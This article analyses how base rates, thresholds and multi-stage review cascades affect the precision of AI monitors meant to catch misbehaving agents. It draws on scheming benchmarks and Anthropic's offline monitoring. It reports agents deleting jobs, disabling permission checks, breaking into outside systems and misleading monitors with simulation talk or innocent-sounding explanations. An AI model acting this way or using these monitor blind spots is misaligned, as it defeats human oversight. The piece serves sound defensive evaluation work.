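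Error rates can also change with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as a measurement above a threshold. In a healthier population, fewer people are above the threshold, and those who are tend to be only just above it. The test then misses a larger share of the sick but wrongly flags a smaller share of the healthy. In this model the likelihood ratio rises as the disease becomes rarer, so precision falls less steeply than it would with fixed error rates. Something similar may happen with a newer AI model that misbehaves less often and less flagrantly. The monitor would miss a larger share of the remaining misbehaviour, and the cleaner sessions would set off fewer false flags. But this isn't safe to assume, because a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour would lower the TPR without making harmless sessions look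 any cleaner.

A company also has some control over prevalence. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against deepfakes, points out that checking only high-value decision points can raise the effective base rate. Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and half of the bad ones occur in the 1% of sessions where agents have access to sensitive systems. Within that 1%, one session in 200 is bad, and the example monitor's precision rises from 0.9% to 31%. However, the company then leaves the other half of the bad sessions unmonitored. The gain may be smaller in practice, because harmless work on sensitive systems probably contains more hard negatives.

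Independence matters much more for repeated flags than for a single flag, where the formula gives the right average even if bad sessions come in clusters. If the example monitor flags two pieces of an agent's work and its errors on them are independent, the odds of misbehaviour are multiplied by 90 × 90, or 8,100. At a base rate of one in 10,000, that raises the probability of misbehaviour to about 45%. If an unusual but harmless project sets off the monitor every time, however, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 0.9%. Axelsson treated each group of 10 records as a separate event, but acknowledged that an intruder using a stolen identity might leave traces in many more records.

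The most important exception arises because Axelsson treats all alarms as equal. Most monitors give a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A likelihood ratio of 90 is an average over everything above the threshold, and the highest scores may be much stronger evidence. Suppose that at a stricter threshold the same monitor flags 40% of bad sessions and 0.01% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then 4,000, and if one session in 10,000 is bad, the precision is 29% instead of 0.9%. Axelsson knew that operators could accept more missed attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms. But a team doesn't have to commit to a single threshold, because it can read the highest-scoring sessions first and continue for as long as it has time.

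Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, did this with a far lower base rate than Axelsson's. They searched more than 370 million emails from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for ones written to trick particular employees into giving up their passwords, and about one email in 20 million was such an attack. Their method scores each event by counting how many other events look at least as innocent on every feature, and sends only the highest-scoring events to the security team. With a budget of 10 alerts a day over about four years, it found 17 of the 19 attacks, according to Ho's slides for the study.

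Precision was still terrible. If the detector used its full budget, it raised about 14,600 alerts, and roughly one in 860 was right. By Axelsson's standard, the security team should have stopped paying attention. But the laboratory's staff typically dealt with about 240 alerts a day, so they could handle ten more. The study is good evidence that ranking can make a very rare event findable, but a count of detected attacks doesn't measure whether people would stay alert through hundreds of consecutive false alarms.

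Ranking could help just as much with AI agents. In the one-in-a-million case, only about nine of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week at Anthropic would contain misbehaviour. If the monitor ranked a tenth of those among its top 50, reviewers who read the top 50 would find nearly one a week, instead of one every four years by choosing at random. This only works if the scores are fine enough to separate the strongest cases. If a monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10 and gives thousands of sessions a 10, reviewers still have to choose among those at random. Serious misbehaviour also has to look suspicious to the monitor, and the Mythos 5 attack got past Anthropic's offline monitors.

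### Why the usual scores hide the problem

Accuracy is the share of all sessions that the monitor classifies correctly. In the earlier table of outcomes, where one session in a thousand was bad, the example monitor classified 98,991 of 100,000 sessions correctly, an accuracy of 99.0%. A monitor that never flags anything would score higher, at 99.9%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on bad sessions and the accuracy on harmless ones, avoids this problem, but it stays at 94.5% for the example monitor however common bad sessions are.

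F1 combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 includes precision, so it depends on the prevalence of bad sessions in the test set. On a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless sessions, the example monitor has an F1 of 0.94. With one bad session in 10,000, its F1 would be 0.02. Test sets are usually much closer to an even split. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

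F1 can even rank monitors in the wrong order. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI monitors can tell from the early steps of a plan that it will end in an unethical act. On its balanced data, Google's Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 0.84 against 0.82. The researchers then recalculated precision for a prevalence of 8%, using the share of malicious requests among real user queries as the closest available proxy. Gemma's precision was 35% and GPT-5.4's was 100%. The 100% presumably means only that GPT-5.4 had no false positives in the sample, and it missed 31% of the unethical plans, compared with Gemma's 14%. Still, a company with few reviewers would probably prefer GPT-5.4 despite its lower F1.

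*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore rejects F1 and reports recall at a false positive rate of up to 10%. This measure does not depend on the test set's mix of good and bad sessions, but 10% is far too lenient for rare misbehaviour. At that limit, even a monitor with perfect recall would have a likelihood ratio of only 10, so if one session in 10,000 were bad, about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

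The most common summary for monitors that give scores is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but precision does. The statistical detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.88, but at the threshold they set on training data, its precision was 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one, and 0.4% at an attack rate of 0.1%.

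AUROC also gives equal weight to every false positive rate (FPR) from 0 to 100%, although no company could use a monitor that flags half of its harmless sessions. If reviewers can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.2%, only the part of the curve up to that rate matters, and it contributes at most 0.002 to the area. A monitor that catches no misbehaviour at FPRs up to 0.2%, and all of it at higher FPRs, is useless to these reviewers but has an AUROC of 0.998.

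*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) shows how AUROC and balanced accuracy can mislead in privacy research, where an attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The paper describes a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else. The attack is a serious threat to those people, but its AUROC is barely above 0.5. The paper also tests a simple real attack with a balanced accuracy of 60%. Among the 1% of examples where its confidence was highest, this attack was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no training examples.

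*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compares AI monitors on 4,200 decisions, 503 of them violations. Monitors built on Astra and Gemini had an AUROC of 0.96, and a simpler filter for one class of action had 0.90. But 98% of the filter's flags were right, compared with 72% and 74% for the two monitors. Violations made up 12% of the decisions, which is a very high rate by the standards of real deployments.

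Security researchers have known about these mistakes for years and still make them. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. Forty-nine researchers who had written such papers answered a survey, and 77% of them agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in the field.

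It's less clear that AUROC itself is to blame. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision against recall when bad cases are rare, because readers of ROC plots tend to misjudge what a low false positive rate means. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) defends AUROC as a measure of how well a model separates two groups, which was never meant to measure precision or the cost of errors. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally better for comparing models, and that it can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. These objections seem right, but someone deciding whether to deploy a monitor still can't work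 out from the area under either curve how many of the flags they read will be correct.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the low end is visible. Anyone can then use those figures to calculate precision at their own prevalence. The prevalence is rarely known, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* advises giving precision over a range of plausible prevalences. Abbasi and colleagues suggest rates such as 1% to 10%, but that range is too high for much of the misbehaviour that companies report from internal use. If one session in 10,000 is bad, the relevant figure is the TPR at an FPR of about 0.01%.

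## How accurate automated monitors have proved in tests

Published tests of AI monitors rarely come close to a false positive rate of 0.01%. In three benchmarks from 2026, the better monitors caught roughly 85% to 99% of bad cases, but with false positive rates of 10% or more. A monitor that does well in these tests could be very useful or almost useless against misbehaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000, and readers mostly can't tell which from the published scores.

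### Staged scheming

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors could detect scheming, the pursuit of a hidden goal, from an agent's visible actions, without seeing its private reasoning. Real examples are scarce, so the researchers chose their monitors using 2,000 synthetic sessions. In half of these, one model wrote everything, including the outputs of the agent's tools. In the rest, one model played the agent and another simulated its computer. Each candidate monitor paired one of 15 prompts with one of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) and rated every session's suspiciousness from 1 to 10.

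The researchers then tested the best candidates on 7,500 more realistic sessions from ControlArena, a set of environments in which agents run real commands inside sandboxes. The agents did ordinary tasks, such as extracting error logs or setting up cloud storage. In half the sessions, the agent also had a secret side task, such as adding a backdoor or forwarding sensitive emails. The researchers deleted the instruction for the side task from the record before the monitor read it.

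A program checked whether each side task had succeeded. The researchers excluded the roughly 49% of side-task runs in which it had not, because they couldn't tell whether the agent had tried and failed or had ignored the instruction. The test therefore covers only completed sabotage, while a monitor in real use also has to judge unfinished attempts.

The study's main score is the average detection rate over false positive rates from 0 to 20%. Guessing would score 0.1, and a perfect monitor would score 1. The monitors chosen on the two synthetic datasets scored 0.853 and 0.866. More elaborate tuning mostly didn't help, because changing a prompt to fix one kind of error tended to cause another. Fine-tuning an open model, Kimi K2.6, did no better than choosing a good prompt for it.

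An average over this range is a poor guide to how much a monitor catches at the lowest false positive rates. Even if a higher suspicion score is always stronger evidence of scheming than a lower one, a monitor that averages 0.866 could catch anywhere from 19% to 88% of scheming sessions at a false positive rate of 1%, and anywhere from 0.2% to 85% at 0.01%. If one session in 10,000 were bad, the precision at the 0.01% rate would be between 0.2% and 46%. The paper plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, but it has only 3,750 harmless sessions. A single false flag moves the false positive rate by 0.027 percentage points, so even the full curve can't reliably show what happens at 0.01%.

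Performance also varied a lot between environments. With its best prompt, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.99 on command-line tasks but only 0.75 in an environment where the agent edits code for running or evaluating AI models and may secretly disable the oversight. The second environment is much closer to the work agents do inside AI companies. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.78 on a set of long office-style tasks, but that score is probably too high, because the researchers had to drop the 45% of those sessions that were too long for their set-up.

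Storf and colleagues also read the monitors' explanations. Successful monitors often detected needlessly complicated code, or a mismatch between the agent's actions and its report to the user. Sometimes the agent revealed its intent, for example in a code comment about keeping a change "subtle". An agent just instructed to misbehave may be more likely to leave such a comment than one with a goal of its own, so this clue could be less common in real scheming. The monitors often missed agents that openly disclosed a suspicious action and gave an innocent technical reason for it.

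### Monitors that answer yes or no

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with a misbehaving and a harmless response to the same task. Most of the responses are answers to questions, pieces of code or solutions to reasoning problems, which are much simpler than an agent's session. The misbehaviour includes writing insecure code, agreeing with a wrong answer the user suggested, and exploiting a loophole in how the work is graded.

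The study reports each model's miss rate (1 minus recall) and false alarm rate (the false positive rate). Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 15% of the misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless responses. When the prompt also required it to quote evidence for any accusation, it missed 7% and wrongly flagged 58%.

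Asking the monitor to quote evidence made each flag less informative, lowering the likelihood ratio from 2.4 to 1.6. The same happened with GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, but Alibaba's Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for quotations encourages a monitor to over-interpret text that looks incriminating.

These results are poor, but they probably understate what AI monitors can do. The researchers concentrated on fairly cheap models, many of which are now more than a year old. More importantly, every monitor had to answer yes or no, so nobody could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms. Storf and colleagues compared answer formats on their synthetic data. A monitor built on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.27 when it answered yes or no once, 0.50 when they averaged five such answers, and 0.905 when it gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

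Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a better monitor. Training on examples of insecure code cut its miss rate on insecure code from 59% to zero and its false alarm rate from 29% to 3%, but raised its miss rate on coding answers that exploited a loophole from 49% to 86%. When trained on the full set of 153,581 examples, which included no loophole cases, the model still missed 70% of such cases. A monitor's low error rate on known misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that it will catch kinds the developers haven't thought of.

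### The floor under the false positive rate

The benchmark from Pramod and colleagues at Oxford tests how well monitors detect misuse, so its detection rates don't apply directly to misaligned agents. It has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts with two kinds of attack. In one, a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. In the other, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and recorded how many attacks each could catch while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

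The results depended heavily on what the monitor had to judge. With Google's Gemma 4, a monitor that read the conversation and judged the agent's latest action caught 94% of the split-up requests and 99.7% of the hidden instructions. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation caught 96% of the split-up requests but was close to guessing on the hidden instructions. In the hidden-instruction part of the benchmark, the harmless transcripts also contain a malicious instruction, which the agent ignores. The second monitor reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent had followed it.

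It also had no usable threshold, because it gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the highest possible score. The strictest possible rule, to flag only transcripts with the top score, would still flag all of those. In general, if a share *φ* of harmless sessions gets the top score, then every threshold that flags anything has

FPR ≥ *φ*.

This floor applies to any monitor whose scores have a maximum, including monitors for misalignment. Nine of the 14 prompted configurations run on Gemma 4 had a floor above 10% on hidden instructions. With a limit of 2% instead of 10%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack had no usable threshold.

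Averaging several ratings, as the researchers did with Gemma, makes the scale finer but doesn't separate sessions that get a 10 every time. Reviewers could reduce their workload by reading a random sample of the sessions with the top score, but recall would fall in proportion and precision wouldn't improve.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message a single whole-number score, so no threshold was available between 9 and 10. The researchers ran it on a quarter of the transcripts. When it judged the agent's actions, a threshold of 9 flagged 14.5% of the harmless transcripts with split-up requests. A threshold of 10 flagged none of them and caught 55% of the attacks. The stricter threshold is more promising for rare misbehaviour, although finding no false flags in roughly 130 harmless transcripts shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 2.3%.

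Training can make a monitor worse at ranking sessions. Storf and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 to answer 1 for harmless sessions and 10 for scheming ones. At the most aggressive training setting, about 87% of its answers on new sessions were soon either 1 or 10, and it lost much of its ability to rank them. A developer can easily spot this kind of failure by counting how many different scores a monitor gives. Pramod and colleagues found that, in one set-up, a monitor used up its text allowance on reasoning before it reached a score. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and the monitor did no better than chance.

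The harmless transcripts can also be too easy to recognise as harmless. The Oxford researchers made versions of the split-up requests in which the agent refuses at the first clearly harmful step, so it never does the damage. On most models, the action-judging monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these harmless transcripts. A deployment where agents often receive and refuse harmful requests would therefore have far more false flags than expected from the 10% limit.

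### From half bad to one in 10,000

The test sets in these benchmarks contain a much higher share of bad cases than ordinary traffic does. About half of the sessions or samples are bad in the first two benchmarks, and more than half are bad in the Oxford benchmark. The table uses Bayes' rule to show what the measured error rates would mean if half of the cases were bad, and if one in 10,000 were.

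| Monitor and task | Recall | False positive rate | False flags per correct flag, half bad | False flags per correct flag, 1 in 10,000 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes or no | 85% | 36% | 0.4 | 4,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with evidence | 93% | 58% | 0.6 | 6,200 |
| Gemma 4 judging actions, split-up requests | 94% | 10% | 0.1 | 1,100 |
| Gemma 4 judging actions, hidden instructions | 99.7% | 10% | 0.1 | 1,000 |

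The Gemma monitor's two results mean that about nine in ten of its flags were correct in the test, but only about one in a thousand would be correct if misbehaviour occurred in one in 10,000 cases.

No company could operate at these settings anyway, because a false positive rate of 10% to 20% would produce 50 to 200 times as many flags as Anthropic's monitors, which flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. The average that Storf and colleagues report has the same weakness as AUROC. Performance at false positive rates up to 0.2% can contribute at most 0.01 to a monitor's score, less than the difference between their two chosen monitors. A company that picked the monitor with the higher score could easily end up with the one that is worse at the setting it would use.

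The benchmarks are reasonable evidence that AI monitors can distinguish staged misbehaviour from ordinary work, and that asking for a graded score and judging what the agent did both help. But they don't measure how well the monitors perform at low false positive rates, which matters most when misbehaviour is rare. Haiku's 55% with no false flags suggests that some monitors may perform quite well at such rates.

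The recall figures may not hold up in deployment either. Pramod and colleagues cite AI control experiments, in which researchers stage deliberate sabotage. Monitors in those experiments detected less when the agent tried to avoid notice. Pramod and colleagues warn that their own results provide no evidence about how monitors perform against a deliberate adversary.

### Proving that false flags are very rare

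Testing monitors at much lower false positive rates would help, but the amount of data needed soon becomes enormous. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, a developer needs about three million harmless sessions with no false flags to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. A monitor with exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance of raising no false flags in that many sessions. If one false flag occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million sessions to support the same claim.

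A good monitor can easily fail such a test. Suppose that it truly averages one false flag per two million sessions, half the limit that the developer wants to prove it meets. Over three million sessions, it would raise 1.5 false flags on average and have only a 22% chance of raising none. To pass about three times in four, it would need a rate one-tenth of the limit.

The three benchmarks are far smaller than this. Storf and colleagues used the largest number of harmless sessions, 3,750. Even if a monitor had raised no false flags on these, the test would have shown only that its false positive rate was below about 0.08%. If one session in 10,000 were bad, that monitor's precision could still be as low as 11%, even with perfect recall. The Oxford benchmark tested its monitors on 525 harmless transcripts for split-up requests and 853 for hidden instructions, so the corresponding limits are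 about 0.6% and 0.4%.

Small samples also make it hard to set a threshold. The Oxford researchers chose thresholds on 58 harmless transcripts, aiming for a false positive rate of 10%, and then measured the rate on the other 525. One monitor's rate was 13% and another's was 1.3%. The second monitor caught only 54% of the attacks, compared with 86% at the best threshold that kept false positives within 10%.

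With millions of sessions, errors in the labels become a bigger problem than the sample size. If a share *e* of the supposedly harmless sessions is in fact bad, the monitor will correctly flag some of them, and the developer will count those flags as errors. For small *e*,

measured FPR ≈ true FPR + *e* × TPR.

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on three million sessions of real traffic, of which one in 10,000, or about 300, are bad. A monitor with 90% recall flags 270 of them. If the developer assumes that all the traffic is harmless, the monitor will seem to have a false positive rate of at least 0.009%, or 90 times the target of one in a million, even if it never flags a harmless session. Having people read every flag helps a lot, but if they wrongly clear just 1% of the 270 bad sessions, about three will look like false positives, which is enough to reach the target rate. Reviewers can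 also wrongly confirm flags on harmless sessions, which makes the monitor look better than it is.

Current benchmarks don't have labels anywhere near this accurate, and they don't need them to measure false positive rates of 10%. Storf and colleagues count a session as harmless if the agent had no side task, although agents sometimes misbehave without one. For part of their benchmark, Yang and colleagues took pairs of answers to harmful requests and labelled as harmless the one people had preferred in earlier ratings, although the preferred answer can still be harmful. In the Oxford benchmark, 105 of the 1,164 transcripts with supposedly harmful split-up requests contained no concretely harmful action, and the researchers excluded them when calculating recall.

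A developer could instead generate millions of sessions in which misbehaviour is almost impossible, for example by replaying scripted work, which would make the labels much more reliable. But scripted sessions would probably lack the outages, odd permissions and unusual projects that cause false flags in real use, so a very low false positive rate on them would be weak evidence of a low rate in deployment.

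## Passing flags through several stages of review

A company can check its monitor's flags again before anyone acts on them. In a review cascade, a monitor that is cheap to run reads every session, a more careful one reads the sessions the first flagged, and people read those that the second also flags. This helps because the first monitor filters out a much larger share of harmless sessions than of bad ones, so bad sessions are more common among those the second monitor reads.

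Suppose a stage passes on a share *t* of the bad sessions it reads and a share *a* of all the sessions it reads. Then

prevalence after the stage = prevalence before it × (*t* ÷ *a*).

A stage that passes on 1% of sessions can raise the prevalence by at most a factor of 100, and only if it misses nothing.

Over several stages it is easier to work in odds. Each stage multiplies the odds that a session is bad by its own likelihood ratio *L*, so

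final odds = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃ and so on.

Total recall is the product of the recalls at each stage. Both products assume that the stages' errors are independent, meaning that a false flag or a miss at one stage doesn't make the same error more likely at the next.

### Three stages from one in a million

In this example, 100 of 100 million sessions are bad, or one in a million. Each stage, like the monitor in the earlier examples, flags 90% of the bad sessions it reads and 1% of the harmless ones.

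| | Bad sessions left | Harmless sessions left | Precision | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% | 100% |
| After one stage | 90 | 999,999 | 0.009% | 90% |
| After two stages | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 81% |
| After three stages | 73 | 100 | 42% | 73% |

After three stages, people could read all 173 remaining sessions and find 73 bad ones. A fourth stage would leave about 66 bad sessions and one harmless one.

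The cascade also reduces recall, because each stage misses a tenth of the bad sessions that reach it. No later stage can recover them, so total recall can never exceed the lowest recall of any single stage. False flags are less of a problem early on because a later stage can still remove them. An early stage should therefore usually flag sessions readily, even if that worsens its likelihood ratio.

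Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, describes a change to one of the company's first-stage monitors that made it reason in writing before giving a verdict. On 69 test runs in which the model had achieved a side objective, the detection rate rose from 70% to 93%. But the share of ordinary internal traffic that the monitor flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, the likelihood ratio fell from about 230 to 93. That could be a bad tradeoff for a monitor whose flags go straight to people, but it was probably a good one for this monitor because a second stage reviews its flags.

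If the stages are independent, their order affects the cost but not the final precision or recall. Suppose a quick check costs one unit per session and a careful one costs 100. Running the careful check first, on every session, costs about 100 units per session, while running it only on the 1% of sessions that the quick check flags reduces the total to about two.

A company can also recover some recall by running two different monitors at the first stage and sending a session to the next stage if either flags it. If both are as good as the example monitor and their errors are independent, together they catch 99% of bad sessions and flag about 2% of harmless ones. Two further stages then leave about 80 bad sessions and 199 harmless ones. People would have to read about 106 more sessions than in the table to find seven more bad ones, but the extra reading seems well worth doing if the misbehaviour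 is serious.

### When the stages make the same mistakes

Real monitors are unlikely to make independent errors, because they often run on similar models, read the same transcript and look for the same signs. The second stage also reads only sessions that the first stage flagged, and the harmless ones among them are harder than usual to tell from misbehaviour. For example, the simple detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged these harmless sessions about three times as often as ordinary harmless ones. A developer who measures a second-stage monitor on ordinary traffic will therefore probably overestimate how much it adds.

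Even a small overlap between the stages' false alarms can make a cascade far less effective. Suppose that one harmless session in 1,000 looks so suspicious that every stage flags it, perhaps because the agent is doing authorised security work. Suppose also that each stage still flags 1% of all harmless sessions, and that the stages' errors on the other 999 are independent of one another.

| | Harmless sessions left, independent errors | Precision | Harmless sessions left, some shared errors | Precision |
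|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one stage | 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| After two stages | 10,000 | 0.8% | 108,000 | 0.075% |
| After three stages | 100 | 42% | 100,000 | 0.073% |

With shared errors, the third stage slightly lowers precision, because it removes 10% of the remaining bad sessions and only about 7% of the harmless ones. If a share *h* of harmless sessions stays flagged through every stage and the prevalence is *p*, extra stages can't raise precision above about *p* ÷ (*p* + *h*), which here is 0.1%.

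If two stages miss the same 10% of bad sessions, total recall is 90%, compared with 81% if their misses are independent. But when misses are shared, the cascade may miss the same kind of misbehaviour every time. If each bad session independently has a 73% chance of being flagged by all three stages of a cascade and reaching a person, the chance that at least one of five bad sessions of the same kind does so is 99.9%. If that kind falls in a shared blind spot, the chance is zero, however many sessions there are.

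### Anthropic's offline monitoring

The April update describes two monitors built on Claude Opus 4.6. The first reads only the model's completions, including its written reasoning. It covers most internal users and reads every completion from the most common agent software, plus 5% of other completions that show signs of tool use. The second also reads the prompt. It samples 25% of the exchanges in which an agent takes an action through the common software, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. It also reads everything the first monitor flags.

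Sampling affects recall just as a stage of review does. An agent's prompt normally includes the record of the session so far, so a bad act appears in the exchange where it happens and in every later one in the session. If the monitor samples a share *c* of exchanges at random, and the act appears in *n* of them, the chance of sampling at least one that contains the act is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*.

| Share sampled | 10 exchanges remaining | 100 exchanges remaining |
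|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

The 25% rate therefore covers most long sessions quite well, as Anthropic points out. The lower rates miss most bad acts unless the session is very long or the completion-only monitor flags something.

The completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read, and the other monitor flagged about 1%. These rates are higher than the one or two transcripts per thousand that Pistillo and colleagues report, probably because the rates are calculated over different totals. A second stage filters out common kinds of false flag, which removes 95% of the other monitor's flags. A summarising tool picks out the most concerning of the rest, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. In all, researchers review around 50 transcripts a week by hand.

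To test the second stage, Anthropic added five transcripts to a day's traffic from an internal exercise in which people had staged misbehaviour. The stage kept four of them. A stage that keeps 80% of bad transcripts and 5% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 16. But with only five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad transcripts kept runs from 28% to 99%.

Even the bottom of that range would be far better than choosing flags at random. In the one-in-a-million case, about nine bad transcripts are flagged each week. Reviewers would find about seven of them if 80% were among the 50 transcripts they read, and two or three if 28% were.

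Ordinary misbehaviour probably reaches a researcher less often than the planted transcripts did. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic would have liked to see them, since the deletions clearly went against what the users wanted. If the stages use different criteria for what counts as bad, people see only the sessions that meet all of them.

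The company did not run the same test on the second stage behind its completion-only monitor. It also regularly updates the filters without measuring the effect on recall, so the four-out-of-five figure may already be out of date. However, the pipeline found several of the most important dangerous actions during Mythos Preview's internal use, and several instances of dishonesty that nothing else had detected.

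By August, the monitor that reads prompts was running on Claude Opus 4.8, with much the same sampling rates. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that roughly half of the text from agent software reached this monitor at some point, and that about 50 transcripts a week still went to human reviewers. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

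Another incident involved an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

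### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic also used a cascade to search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, though it built this one to find only that kind of event. In July the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it used AI agents to find the cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. This step missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained the fourth incident, an attack in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

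The search had left out the January transcript, so no monitor reviewed it. Choosing what to search is a stage of review with its own recall, and people can easily forget to count it.

Anthropic then searched much more widely, including non-cyber tests, training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. A first scan of 481 million transcripts looked for anything that suggested a connection to the internet, for instance a web address or a public IP address. It passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a second reading. This search found the seven known runs again and no other cases as serious.

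| Transcripts selected | Number | Known bad runs among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the wide search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Those with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Those in the July search | 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |

The first scan sent 1.9% of the transcripts to the next stage and kept all seven known runs, so it raised their prevalence by a factor of 52. Choosing only the July transcripts would have raised it by a factor of about 2,900 but missed one of the seven runs. The wider search was the better choice for an investigation into whether anything else had gone wrong, since Claude could do the extra reading.

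When Claude did the second reading, the prevalence was still lower than the worked example's one in a million. If Claude had wrongly flagged 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, it would have raised about 92,000 false flags. For half of its flags to be right, it could have raised only seven false ones, a false positive rate of less than one in a million. A search like this therefore needs very strict criteria at the second stage, or more stages before people read the results.

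Finding all seven known runs again is encouraging but doesn't prove much about recall. If the runs were a random sample of all such incidents, seven out of seven would put recall above 65% with 95% confidence. But four of the runs were attacks on the same target in the same test, so it is safer to count those as one incident, which leaves four incidents and lowers the limit to 47%. The runs were also not a random sample, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the wider search. And a scan for signs of internet access would probably miss serious misbehaviour that stayed inside the company's own systems.

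### Giving the stages different evidence

Anthropic also ran part of its regular offline pipeline on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The pipeline flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled the monitor. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

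The first-stage monitors also flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic in April. If the two rates are comparable, the likelihood ratio was about 1, so a flag on one of Mythos 5's actions was hardly any evidence of an attack.

Sparse sampling would have made matters worse. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 actions in traffic sampled at 0.2%, so the monitor reads about two of them. If it flags half of the attack's actions and the flags are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of the actions it reads. If it flags 1% of them, the chance is 2%.

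Another monitor that reads the same reasoning might not help, because the reasoning could persuade that monitor too. A stage that reads different evidence seems more promising. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the results of each action without the earlier context, and these instances were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system.

But removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake. The pipeline would also have flagged the third incident, in which an internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. It would be safer to run one monitor with the reasoning and another without, and pass on a transcript if either flags it. This produces more false flags, but later stages can deal with many of them. Anthropic has taken a related approach by adding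 a separate monitor for its internal traffic, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

### What companies report about the whole pipeline

GovAI's main criticism of published monitoring results is that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how often those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. As the deleted jobs showed, the difference can be important. The criticism is slightly too strong for the April update, which does give the result for the five planted transcripts. But that is one small test of one of the two monitors' pipelines, and most of the published detection rates are for the first stage.

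GovAI recommends that companies report:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of staged attacks that the pipeline sends to human review
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks companies to make the staged attacks resemble real ones.

The first three figures multiply to give the recall of the whole regime:

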